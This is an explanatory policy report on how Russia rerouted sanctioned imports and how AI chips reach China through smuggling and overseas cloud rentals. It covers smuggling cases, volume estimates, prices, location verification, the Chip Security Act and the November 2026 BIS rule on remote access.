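Russia found some goods easier to replace than others. Before the war it bought most of its integrated circuits through the Netherlands. These purchases were about $20 million a month in 2021 but rose to $63 million that December, apparently to build up a stock. Once the war began, Hong Kong, a centre for reselling chips, became the main source. According to Risinger and colleagues, its shipments hardly replaced even the Dutch ones, and many were probably Western chips resold at a markup. Bearings and other mechanical parts were easier to find. Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand sold Russia so many that its imports of these parts have probably fallen little.

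Central Asia got a lot of attention early in the war because goods that reach Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan can enter Russia without customs checks. Simola (2023) found in *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products* that exports of some technology from Central Asia and the Caucasus had grown dramatically but were still a moderate share of Russia's imports. Risinger and Hilgenstock see little evidence of large-scale diversion through Russia's customs union, except for some goods such as network equipment. Some of these flows grew again in 2025, according to a Washington research group's report described in The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade*.

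China's larger share could mean that Russia switched to Chinese products, which would be substitution, or that Western products now pass through China. The statistics of Russia's trading partners do not say which. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, could tell them apart because they had Russian customs records up to December 2023, which list where each shipment was made. They compared banned flows with flows that stayed legal, before and after the invasion:

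- Imports of banned goods from the countries that had banned them fell by 62%.
- Imports of the same goods from friendly countries, such as China and Turkey, rose by nearly 150%. Almost all of the increase was rerouting of goods made elsewhere, often in the countries that had imposed the ban.
- Total imports of the banned goods fell by 27%, so the new flows made up for about half of the loss.

Russian firms that had relied on the banned imports lost 14% of their revenue and did not recover it in 2023, so rerouting was far from complete. But Egorov and colleagues add in a footnote that imports of the critical components found in Russian weapons did not fall. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) similarly report in *Working Around Sanctions* that countries outside the sanctions fully made up the loss for a third of all sanctioned products, but for two thirds of the strategic ones.

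This is hard to reconcile with the KSE figures, which show a large fall in exactly the goods that matter for war. Part of the difference arises because most of the KSE's 50 categories include many items that never go into a missile. The KSE figures also rely on the sales to Russia that other countries report. The United Arab Emirates publishes nothing usable, and other countries have reasons to hide such sales, so the real fall is probably smaller. The most likely explanation is that the arms industry gets scarce goods first and civilian firms go without, so deliveries can fall overall while the arms industry loses almost nothing.

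Some routes also closed again. In 2023 India sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million a month of certain electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras. In August 2024 it sold $137 million. A senior US Treasury official had reportedly written to the Indian Banks' Association that July to warn its members about such deals, and in September sales were down to $7 million. The trading companies were numerous and easy to replace, but they all needed a bank, and few banks will risk losing access to the dollar. The Insider's *Tightening loopholes* found that Russia's imports of restricted industrial goods fell from $11 billion in 2023 to $7.7 billion in 2024, although new routes opened through places like Gabon and Haiti. The value of China's exports to Russia grew by over 20% in the first half of 2026, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies,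 though this covers all goods, not just restricted ones.

### What Russia pays

Rerouted goods cost Russia more, though estimates of the increase differ widely because they compare different things. BOFIT research found that the price of export-controlled goods China sold to Russia rose by an average of 87% between 2021 and 2024, against 9% for similar goods sold to other countries (The Moscow Times, *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia*, 2025). Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* puts the increase for Turkey at 25–55%, citing the same research. Russia spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13% fewer, Fortune (2025) reported, so the price of each roughly doubled.

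Risinger and Hilgenstock find that in 2025 Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid, a premium of about 300%. These are average prices per item, so the gap may simply reflect Russia buying better or more specialised versions. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, so the growth since then is stronger evidence than the level. Across all of Russia's suppliers, the premium over world prices stayed below 50% for most of the war and seems to have shrunk lately.

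Little of the extra money seems to pay for detours. Russia's import prices overall rose by 15.7% between the first and second quarters of 2022. The French research centre CEPII (2025) found that transport and insurance account for 3%, while exporters raised their prices by 9% on average, mainly to increase their profits. New suppliers were often cheaper than the old ones. The price Russia pays therefore depends heavily on how many sellers compete for its business. It can buy computer-controlled machine tools almost only from China, and pays a premium of about 300% for them.

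### When rerouting is cheap, and where AI servers fall

Reuter and colleagues contrasted two extremes, Mexican heroin and Thai marijuana. One person in a crowd could carry a valuable load of heroin across the border, so extra enforcement added little to its cost. The marijuana was bulky, had to cross an ocean and had little legitimate shipping to hide among, so even modest enforcement made it expensive. An AI server resembles the heroin in some ways and the marijuana in others.

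| Rerouting is cheap when | Rerouting is dear when | AI servers |
|---|---|---|
| Many middlemen compete | Few sellers exist | Cheap after the first sale, dear at the factory |
| The good is small and valuable | The good is bulky | Cheap for single servers, dear for full racks |
| Much legal trade hides it | Little legal trade exists | Cheap |
| Couriers are easy to replace | Carriers need rare skills or equipment | Cheap |
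| Lost goods cost little to replace | The sender loses most of the final price | Dear |
| The good works without its maker | It needs the maker's parts and engineers | In between |

An eight-GPU server that costs $300,000 and weighs 130 kilograms is worth about $2,300 a kilogram, around half the price of cocaine in Panama. An ordinary freight company can carry it. A drug pilot in the 1980s might have earned $250,000 for one flight because he risked prison, but the driver of a lorry full of servers may not know that the cargo is illegal. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips is harder to smuggle because it weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling and specialists to install it.

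Support from the manufacturer matters less for servers than for chipmaking machines, which need regular visits from its engineers. A smuggled server comes without a warranty, but independent workshops can repair many faults, and the owner can keep spare machines.

The clearest difference between smuggling chips and smuggling drugs is the cost of a loss. Ten thousand chips, enough for a serious training run in 2023, would fill 1,250 of these servers. If the authorities seized one server in four, the smuggler would have to buy 1,667 to deliver 1,250, and the 417 lost would be worth about $125 million. The smuggler would also have to find a seller for the extra 417, which is harder when manufacturers have long waiting lists.

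## Smuggling of AI chips into China

US prosecutors have charged several groups with sending AI servers to China through other countries. In the largest case, they allege that a front company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers. Estimates of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025 vary widely, from about 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling went undetected.

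### How diversion works

In most known cases, a company outside China orders servers and tells the seller that it will use them itself. The servers go to a third country, usually in Southeast Asia, and brokers resell them to customers in China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes the repeated use of respectable-looking buyers, Southeast Asian stopovers and relabelled goods.

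The first sale usually looks legal because, in the years these cases cover, a server maker could sell to a company in Malaysia or Singapore without the licence that a sale to China required. Smugglers break the law by lying about who will use the chips and by then shipping them on to China, a step the manufacturer never sees. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), selling the chips inside China is not a crime under Chinese law, so most of the legal risk falls on people outside the country.

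### The main cases

- **Hao Global (December 2025).** Federal prosecutors in Texas announced that this company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s that reached China, based on the plea agreement.
- **Supermicro (March 2026).** Prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker. They allege in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the three used a Southeast Asian company to buy the $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The broker pleaded guilty in October, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw denies the charges,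 Tom's Hardware reported, and is awaiting trial. The manager is a fugitive.
- **Aperia (Singapore).** Prosecutors accuse an executive, Alan Wei Zhaolun, and three others of misrepresenting themselves to obtain Nvidia servers. The executive pleaded not guilty, as reported by Hess (2026), in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*. The case involves about $390 million of transactions.
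- **Earthmade Computer (October 2026).** The FBI arrested Greg Lui, who owns this small Californian company, over more than $300 million worth of servers. Prosecutors say they went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, according to Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*. No court has tried the case yet.
- **Megaspeed (December 2026).** Prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the Supermicro case and alleged that he had ordered servers on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Shao is a fugitive, and Megaspeed is not a defendant.

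Suspicion of Megaspeed began with a gap between the number of Nvidia GPUs it had imported and the number Nvidia counted at its sites. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, but Nvidia had counted only about 86,000. The other 50,000 might be in China, but they might also be in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia did not visit. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion at Megaspeed.

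In new charges, prosecutors also allege that Shao used his own companies to hide who the servers were for, and that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). The department has said it has no evidence that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, broke the law, according to Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026).

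### Counting the chips that leave

Epoch AI estimates the total number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The diversion method counts chips that leave legal channels outside China, and the resale method counts chips on the market inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip is both diverted and resold, so the two totals should roughly agree.

For the diversion method, Epoch AI collected allegations from 2024 and 2025 that add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90% of the computing power. Epoch AI then adjusts the total down, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and up, because much smuggling stays hidden. In simplified form:

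total = chips alleged × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the share of all smuggled chips that comes to public attention. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also takes off about a fifth for errors in the reporting. Using the middle of each range, the 282,000 shrink to about 153,000. The answer then depends on the detection rate:

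| Detection rate | Estimated total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, with a likely range of 10–80% in its main text but 10–60% in a footnote. Its full simulation, which repeatedly draws every uncertain input at random, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million for this method.

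The 25% comes from detection rates for other crimes. Epoch AI looked at evidence that the authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud, which it judged closer to chip smuggling than the drug trade is. One arrest can expose years of past shipments, because investigators can go back through the invoices. A shipment they discover a year after it arrived counts as detected, even though the buyer still has the chips. The detection rate is therefore very different from the share seized, which measured interdiction at sea.

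A detection rate of 25% means that three smuggled chips go undetected for every one that is found. Two cases dominate the database, so the undetected chips would have to belong either to several more schemes of that size or to a couple of hundred smaller ones with about 2,000 chips each. The smaller schemes seem easier to hide. But if investigators are much better at finding big schemes, applying one rate to every case overstates the total.

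The Earthmade case became public after Epoch AI published its estimate, so it is a small test of whether much smuggling was still hidden. In one transaction, the company allegedly ordered 27 servers for $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 chips at eight per server. Those chips would add only about 3% to the database. Prosecutors took about two years to bring the case, so other cases from 2025 may still be under investigation.

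The Megaspeed charges, however, could lower the estimate. Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the front company in the Supermicro case as separate buyers, but prosecutors now describe orders for Megaspeed as part of the same conspiracy, so the database may count some chips twice.

### Counting the chips on sale

The resale method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom journalists could find, while the rest go straight to users. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000, and dividing by 0.82 gives a total of about 146,000. Epoch AI's own figure for that year is 169,000 chips.

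Some of the evidence comes from open advertisements. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. A seller can advertise chips that a supplier has only promised, and several sellers can list the same batch.

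Through 2025, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines the resale and diversion methods by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion. Its headline estimate has a median of 660,000 and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of China's computing power for AI.

The agreement between the two methods is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both depend on the same few news investigations and some chips appear in both sets of evidence. Averaging the two estimates also narrows the range, which makes the answer look too precise unless their errors are independent.

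### Other estimates

CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended this estimate to 2025. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of the three estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
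| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The estimates differ more in the chips' computing power than in their number. ChinaTalk estimates that 216,000 chips were smuggled in 2025 and Epoch AI estimates 280,000, but Epoch AI assumes that about half were Blackwells, each with more than twice the computing power of an H100. The Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations both support the assumption that a large share were Blackwells. The three estimates aren't independent checks on one another, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI based much of its resale model on CNAS's work.

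C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, worked only from documents. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these purchases were by institutions with ties to the government and the defence industry.

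Those sums are tiny compared with $2.5 billion. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly, and smugglers have good reason to leave the names out. Its findings are therefore better evidence of who the buyers are and which routes they use than of how much they get.

### What a smuggled chip costs

Black-market prices offer a separate way to judge the controls, because they do not depend on a guess about detection. Three large orders in Epoch AI's database have a reported resale value:

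| Broker | H100s or similar chips | Resale value | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| "William" | 2,400 | $120 million | $50,000 |
| "Mike" | 4,800 | $230 million | $48,000 |
| Leslie Zhou | about 2,000 | $103 million | about $51,500 |

Such similar prices suggest a working market in which buyers can compare offers. Epoch AI also estimates the manufacturer's price for the servers in the second and third orders, which implies markups of 28% and 106%. It says resale prices generally might be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

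Most of the markup probably pays brokers for risking prison and for their access to chips that are hard to get. Losses from seizures alone would explain such a markup only if the authorities took between a third and a half of all shipments, and nothing in the known cases suggests a rate that high.

At double the price, a Chinese company gets half as many chips for its money. That 100% premium is still smaller than the premium of about 300% that Russia pays for Chinese machine tools. CNAS cites a *Financial Times* report from September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Chips were expensive to bring in, but their owners apparently had to compete for customers.

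Buyers also respond quickly to new rules. In the about three months after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of AI chips in China, according to *Financial Times* reporting that Epoch AI uses. Buyers would otherwise have spent part of that money on the H20.

### Who checks, and with what money

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a budget of $191 million when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) wrote in June 2025, and the White House had asked Congress for $313 million. Only about $55 million a year went to enforcing export controls, and that amount had fallen after adjusting for inflation even as BIS took on the Russian sanctions and the chip rules. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases.

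More money would buy more end-use checks, which are visits to see whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. The Supermicro case shows how such a check can fail. Prosecutors allege that after the real servers had gone to China, the defendants set up thousands of non-working replicas in rented storage for the manufacturer's auditors, and later prepared some of them for a Commerce Department inspection.

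An inspector who counts boxes on an agreed date is easy to fool. Turning on the machines and checking each chip's identity would take longer but prove much more, and a surprise visit would leave no time to stage anything. Surprise helps here as it does in the smuggling game with hidden inspectors, where the best plan was to choose places at random.

The US Commerce Department has also said it will require licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, with an exception for companies headquartered in the US, according to EconoTimes. This would let officials question a front company before it gets the servers, although they would still need to recognise that its paperwork was misleading.

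### Locating a chip by signal delay

CNAS recommends a technical check called location verification, which would let the owner of a chip prove that it is not in China. One version relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the distance d in kilometres must satisfy

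d ≤ 300 × t / 2 = 150t

Suppose the trusted server is in Singapore and a company says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. Signals in glass fibre travel at roughly two thirds of the speed of light, so a reply from Kuala Lumpur takes at least 3 milliseconds, and perhaps 6 with ordinary network delays. The nearest part of mainland China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds even at the full speed of light. A reply in 6 milliseconds therefore proves that the chip is outside mainland China, though it does not show exactly where the chip is.

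A fast reply proves that the chip is near, because a smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up. A slow reply may just mean that the network is busy. The test also needs trusted servers close to the chips. In Vietnam, one of the transit countries C4ADS identified, Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. A server there would need an answer within about a millisecond to rule China out, and real equipment may not respond that quickly.

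Some evasion would get past the test altogether:

- An owner can keep a chip off the internet. The authorities then learn that it has gone silent, but not where it is.
- Someone who extracts the secret key can have another machine answer from the approved place.
- The test locates the chip and not its user, so it does not reveal a Chinese company using a chip in Malaysia over the internet.

Even so, a chip that stops responding is a useful lead. If 5,000 chips that one company bought stop responding in the same month, BIS knows whom to visit, possibly within weeks instead of years. Replicas in a warehouse would not help the company, because they could not sign the reply.

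On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The requirement would cover a company like Megaspeed, but it is less clear that it would cover a trading company that buys servers from another manufacturer and never intends to run them.

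### The Chip Security Act

A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would turn such checks into law. It would order the Commerce Department to require a way of verifying whether exported AI chips have gone to a forbidden destination. The department could choose signals from the chip, inspections, or statements from the company, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A law that in practice required only statements would have done little in the Supermicro case, where the front company allegedly supplied false statements from the start.

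Nvidia argues that its existing checks work. After a separate 2026 indictment over servers allegedly meant for China through Thailand, it said the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and "did not receive GPUs from us" (CRN, *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). This is evidence that screening stops some buyers. But the front company in the Supermicro case bought from a server maker, whose compliance team the defendants allegedly deceived for more than a year. The $120 million order in the price table was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia's staff, but Epoch AI still counts its chips as smuggled.

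The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who has an interest in the bill as a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but Nvidia has not confirmed this. The company's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad is strong evidence that at least some form of tracking is practical.

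Nvidia's security objection is stronger. In August 2025, the company wrote that building backdoors or kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. Location verification does not need a kill switch, since the chip only has to sign a number and send it back. But any extra software gives attackers more to probe, and foreign customers may not trust a chip that sends its location to the US government.

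The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. Huang, testifying to Scott's committee the same day, acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

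The bill's details may matter as much as the vote. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the version that a House committee passed in March because it calls for "periodic" inspections without saying they must be random. That version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to start requiring the checks. If the final law keeps that deadline, the department could wait until late 2027, and many chips sold before then would have no tracking.

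## Renting restricted chips in other countries

A location check can prove that a chip is in Malaysia, but its user may be in Beijing. Remote access means renting chips in another country and using them over a network. The customer sends data and code to the data centre, where the chips run the job, and downloads the result. If the job was to train a model, the result is a file of weights, the same file the customer would have if it owned the chips.

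For an interdictor, renting is quite different from smuggling. The chip never enters China, so nobody needs false papers for it, and renting was generally lawful until November 2026. The data centre also keeps the chip, so its operator can see how much the customer is using and cut the customer off the same day. Once a smuggled server reaches Shenzhen, the US government has probably lost it for good.

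### How renting came to be legal

BIS said in a January 2009 opinion that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The opinions still stood when the chip controls began in 2022. A company in Shanghai could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Indonesia, although exporting a single H100 to Shanghai required a licence.

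The United States treated buying chips and keeping them abroad differently from renting them. It barred sales of Blackwell chips to Chinese companies, and in 2026 officials were examining whether some firms had shipped them to Chinese subsidiaries in other countries. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of breaking export rules by acquiring servers with GB300s, a type of Blackwell chip, and by using GB300s in Thailand, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). In the November rule BIS also made claims about whether earlier deployments were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

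### How much compute Chinese companies rent

The known deals vary widely in size. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) cites press reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwells in an Indonesian data centre for financial and scientific AI. Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for 15,000 Blackwells. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The research firm SemiAnalysis has reported that ByteDance is the largest customer of the American cloud company Oracle, and that their biggest cluster in Southeast Asia could reach the equivalent of about 250,000 B300s, a type of Blackwell. That would be more than 500,000 H100-equivalents.

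Nobody publishes a total for how much American AI compute China rents, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that it is between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower bound adds up the rentals that journalists have reported. The upper bound starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of American AI chips sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips leaves about 16 million. Removing what the leading American AI developers use leaves 11 million, and sorting through the smaller buyers reduces this to about 9 million.

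The 9 million is what anyone in the world could rent, and most of it surely goes to other customers. It is the most that Chinese customers could have rented while no rule limited them. King thinks the actual figure is probably near 670,000, if the press reports are right. King also cites a ChinaTalk simulation that gave about 1 million. Either figure would put renting on about the same scale as smuggling, for which Epoch AI's median estimate was 660,000.

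King writes that rentals could be raising China's compute by over 60%. That percentage depends on how much compute China already has, and estimates vary. King's figures imply that China has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of its own. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies about 2 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.8 million, based on estimated demand.

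| China's own compute, in H100-equivalents | Increase from renting 670,000 | Increase from renting 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million | 61% | 91% |
| 2 million | 34% | 50% |
| 2.8 million | 24% | 36% |

The three baselines probably cover different dates and may count smuggled chips differently. Even so, the smallest increase in the table, about a quarter, is large for a route that was open to anyone with a credit line.

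### The case for closing the route

The argument for closing it has four premises:

1. Limiting China's access to American AI chips is worth doing.
2. A rented chip is about as useful to an AI developer as an owned one.
3. Chinese developers could not quickly replace the compute they rent.
4. The resulting delay is worth more than what the United States gives up.

Renting chips through the cloud is mostly as useful as owning them. Tan notes that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, need chips on site, but the cloud is good enough for training frontier models, for intelligence analysis and for most commercial work. So for anyone who supports the chip controls, banning the sale while allowing the rental makes little sense. Mike Lawler, who sponsored a bill to close this route, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the controls.

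Tan also reports the objection that INF Tech's 2,300 chips can fine-tune a frontier model but are far too few to train a new one. This is fair for INF Tech but much less so for Tencent, because 15,000 Blackwells running at peak speed could do a training run of 10^25 operations in under four days.

There is some evidence for the third premise, because Moonshot was short of compute even while renting was legal. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that the company stopped taking new subscribers for Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it didn't have enough chips to meet demand. It would not have turned away paying customers if it had spare chips at home.

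### The case for leaving it open

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Those who would leave the route open argue that it gives the United States intelligence, money and leverage, and that closing it would help Huawei.

The intelligence argument is that cloud companies can observe what their customers run, and US law lets the government collect information from American providers about foreigners abroad. But the providers generally say they do not monitor customers' work. Tan also thinks Chinese companies have mostly rented outside the United States because American agencies can see less there.

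American cloud companies have invested more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and many Chinese customers have signed contracts for five to seven years. Supporters of closing off these rentals argue that they help Chinese developers compete with American ones, which could cost the United States more than it earns in rent.

The better argument for allowing rentals is leverage. Washington can end a rental in a crisis, but it cannot take back a chip it has allowed into China. Tan adds that Washington can use this threat only once. However, a cut-off removes only future computation. The customer keeps every model it has already trained, so a cut-off achieves less the longer Washington waits.

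Chinese companies that can rent Nvidia's chips have less reason to buy Chinese ones, such as Huawei's. But Beijing already presses companies to buy Chinese chips, which are in short supply. As long as Chinese factories can sell everything they make, extra demand can raise prices and encourage investment, but it does not immediately increase production. Blocking these rentals also invites retaliation. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the rule appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

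### The November 2026 rule

The US government decided to block much of the renting of restricted chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

The rule controls the supply of chips to a data centre but not the rental contract. A supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Morrison Foerster explain that the requirement also covers an operator that buys chips for other customers and later uses them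 for Chinese customers.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s, which gives

790,000,000 / 50,000 = 15,800 TPP per H100

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A Blackwell has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so fewer than 380 Blackwells reach the limit. INF Tech's reported rental was at least six times the limit, so it would fall under the rule.

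The limit restricts training more than it restricts running models. At peak speed, 760 H100s would need about five months for a training run of 10^25 operations, and perhaps a year in practice. The same chips have enough memory to hold 21 copies of Kimi K3 at one byte per weight.

The limit applies to the combined total for "linked data centres", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit just by dividing a cluster between two buildings.

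Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a cloud company that wants Nvidia's next chips, but much less so to an owner who built one data centre for one Chinese tenant and plans no others.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion there. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports two exemptions. The first exempts companies headquartered in the United States only from the licence requirement for those five countries, provided they file monthly reports. The second covers recommendation systems for online shops and social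 media.

The rule also tightens the checks that chip factories must make on designers' orders and removes the unused export classification for model weights. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the details.

### The first weeks

Companies reacted before the 90 days were up. In the week of the announcement, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwells in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have put loans on hold. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business, according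 to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of that business was probably for non-Chinese customers, since the five-country rule affects them too.

The rule could also slow Chinese developers. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a developer without rented chips releases a major model every twelve months instead of every six. If each new model is as good as one released that day would have been with rented chips, the newest model is on average six months old instead of three, so users lose only three months. But if each release brings only the same improvement as before, the developer progresses at half speed and falls another six months behind every year.

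### Where the traffic could go next

Moonshot was already looking at Europe before the rule came out, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 6 November 2026). The data-centre test applies in Europe too, but a European cloud company can usually buy chips without the country licence that a Malaysian one now needs. BIS therefore has less chance to ask about the company's customers before the sale.

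Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in the United States itself. Selling chips to a data centre in Texas is not an export, so BIS has little power over who rents them. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may even build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. This would expose them more to American intelligence agencies, which they have so far seemed keen to avoid.

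The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by redefining exports to include remote access. BIS could then require licences for the service itself, in the United States and abroad, and penalise cloud companies that break the rules. The House of Representatives passed a version of the bill in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House has since passed a revised version, which was still not law in early December 2026.

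A customer could also rent just under the limit in many places. Renting 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres would provide 7,000 chips. Training a model on them would be awkward, because the chips in one run must constantly exchange results, and connecting the sites might make them "linked". Answering users' questions is easier to divide between sites, since each copy of the model works alone. SemiAnalysis suggests that Chinese developers may now train their models in China and run them overseas.

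The rule could increase demand for smuggled chips, because training at home requires chips at home. Nanos and colleagues find that servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is far too high for ordinary servers. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. If the report is right, the deal combines smuggling and renting, because Moonshot would rent chips that someone else had smuggled in.

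### What BIS can detect

A large rental is harder to hide than a smuggled server because a cluster of 15,000 chips needs a building, a large electricity supply and a customer who pays every month. Few companies can host a cluster that size, and an operator that wants more chips has a reason to cooperate.

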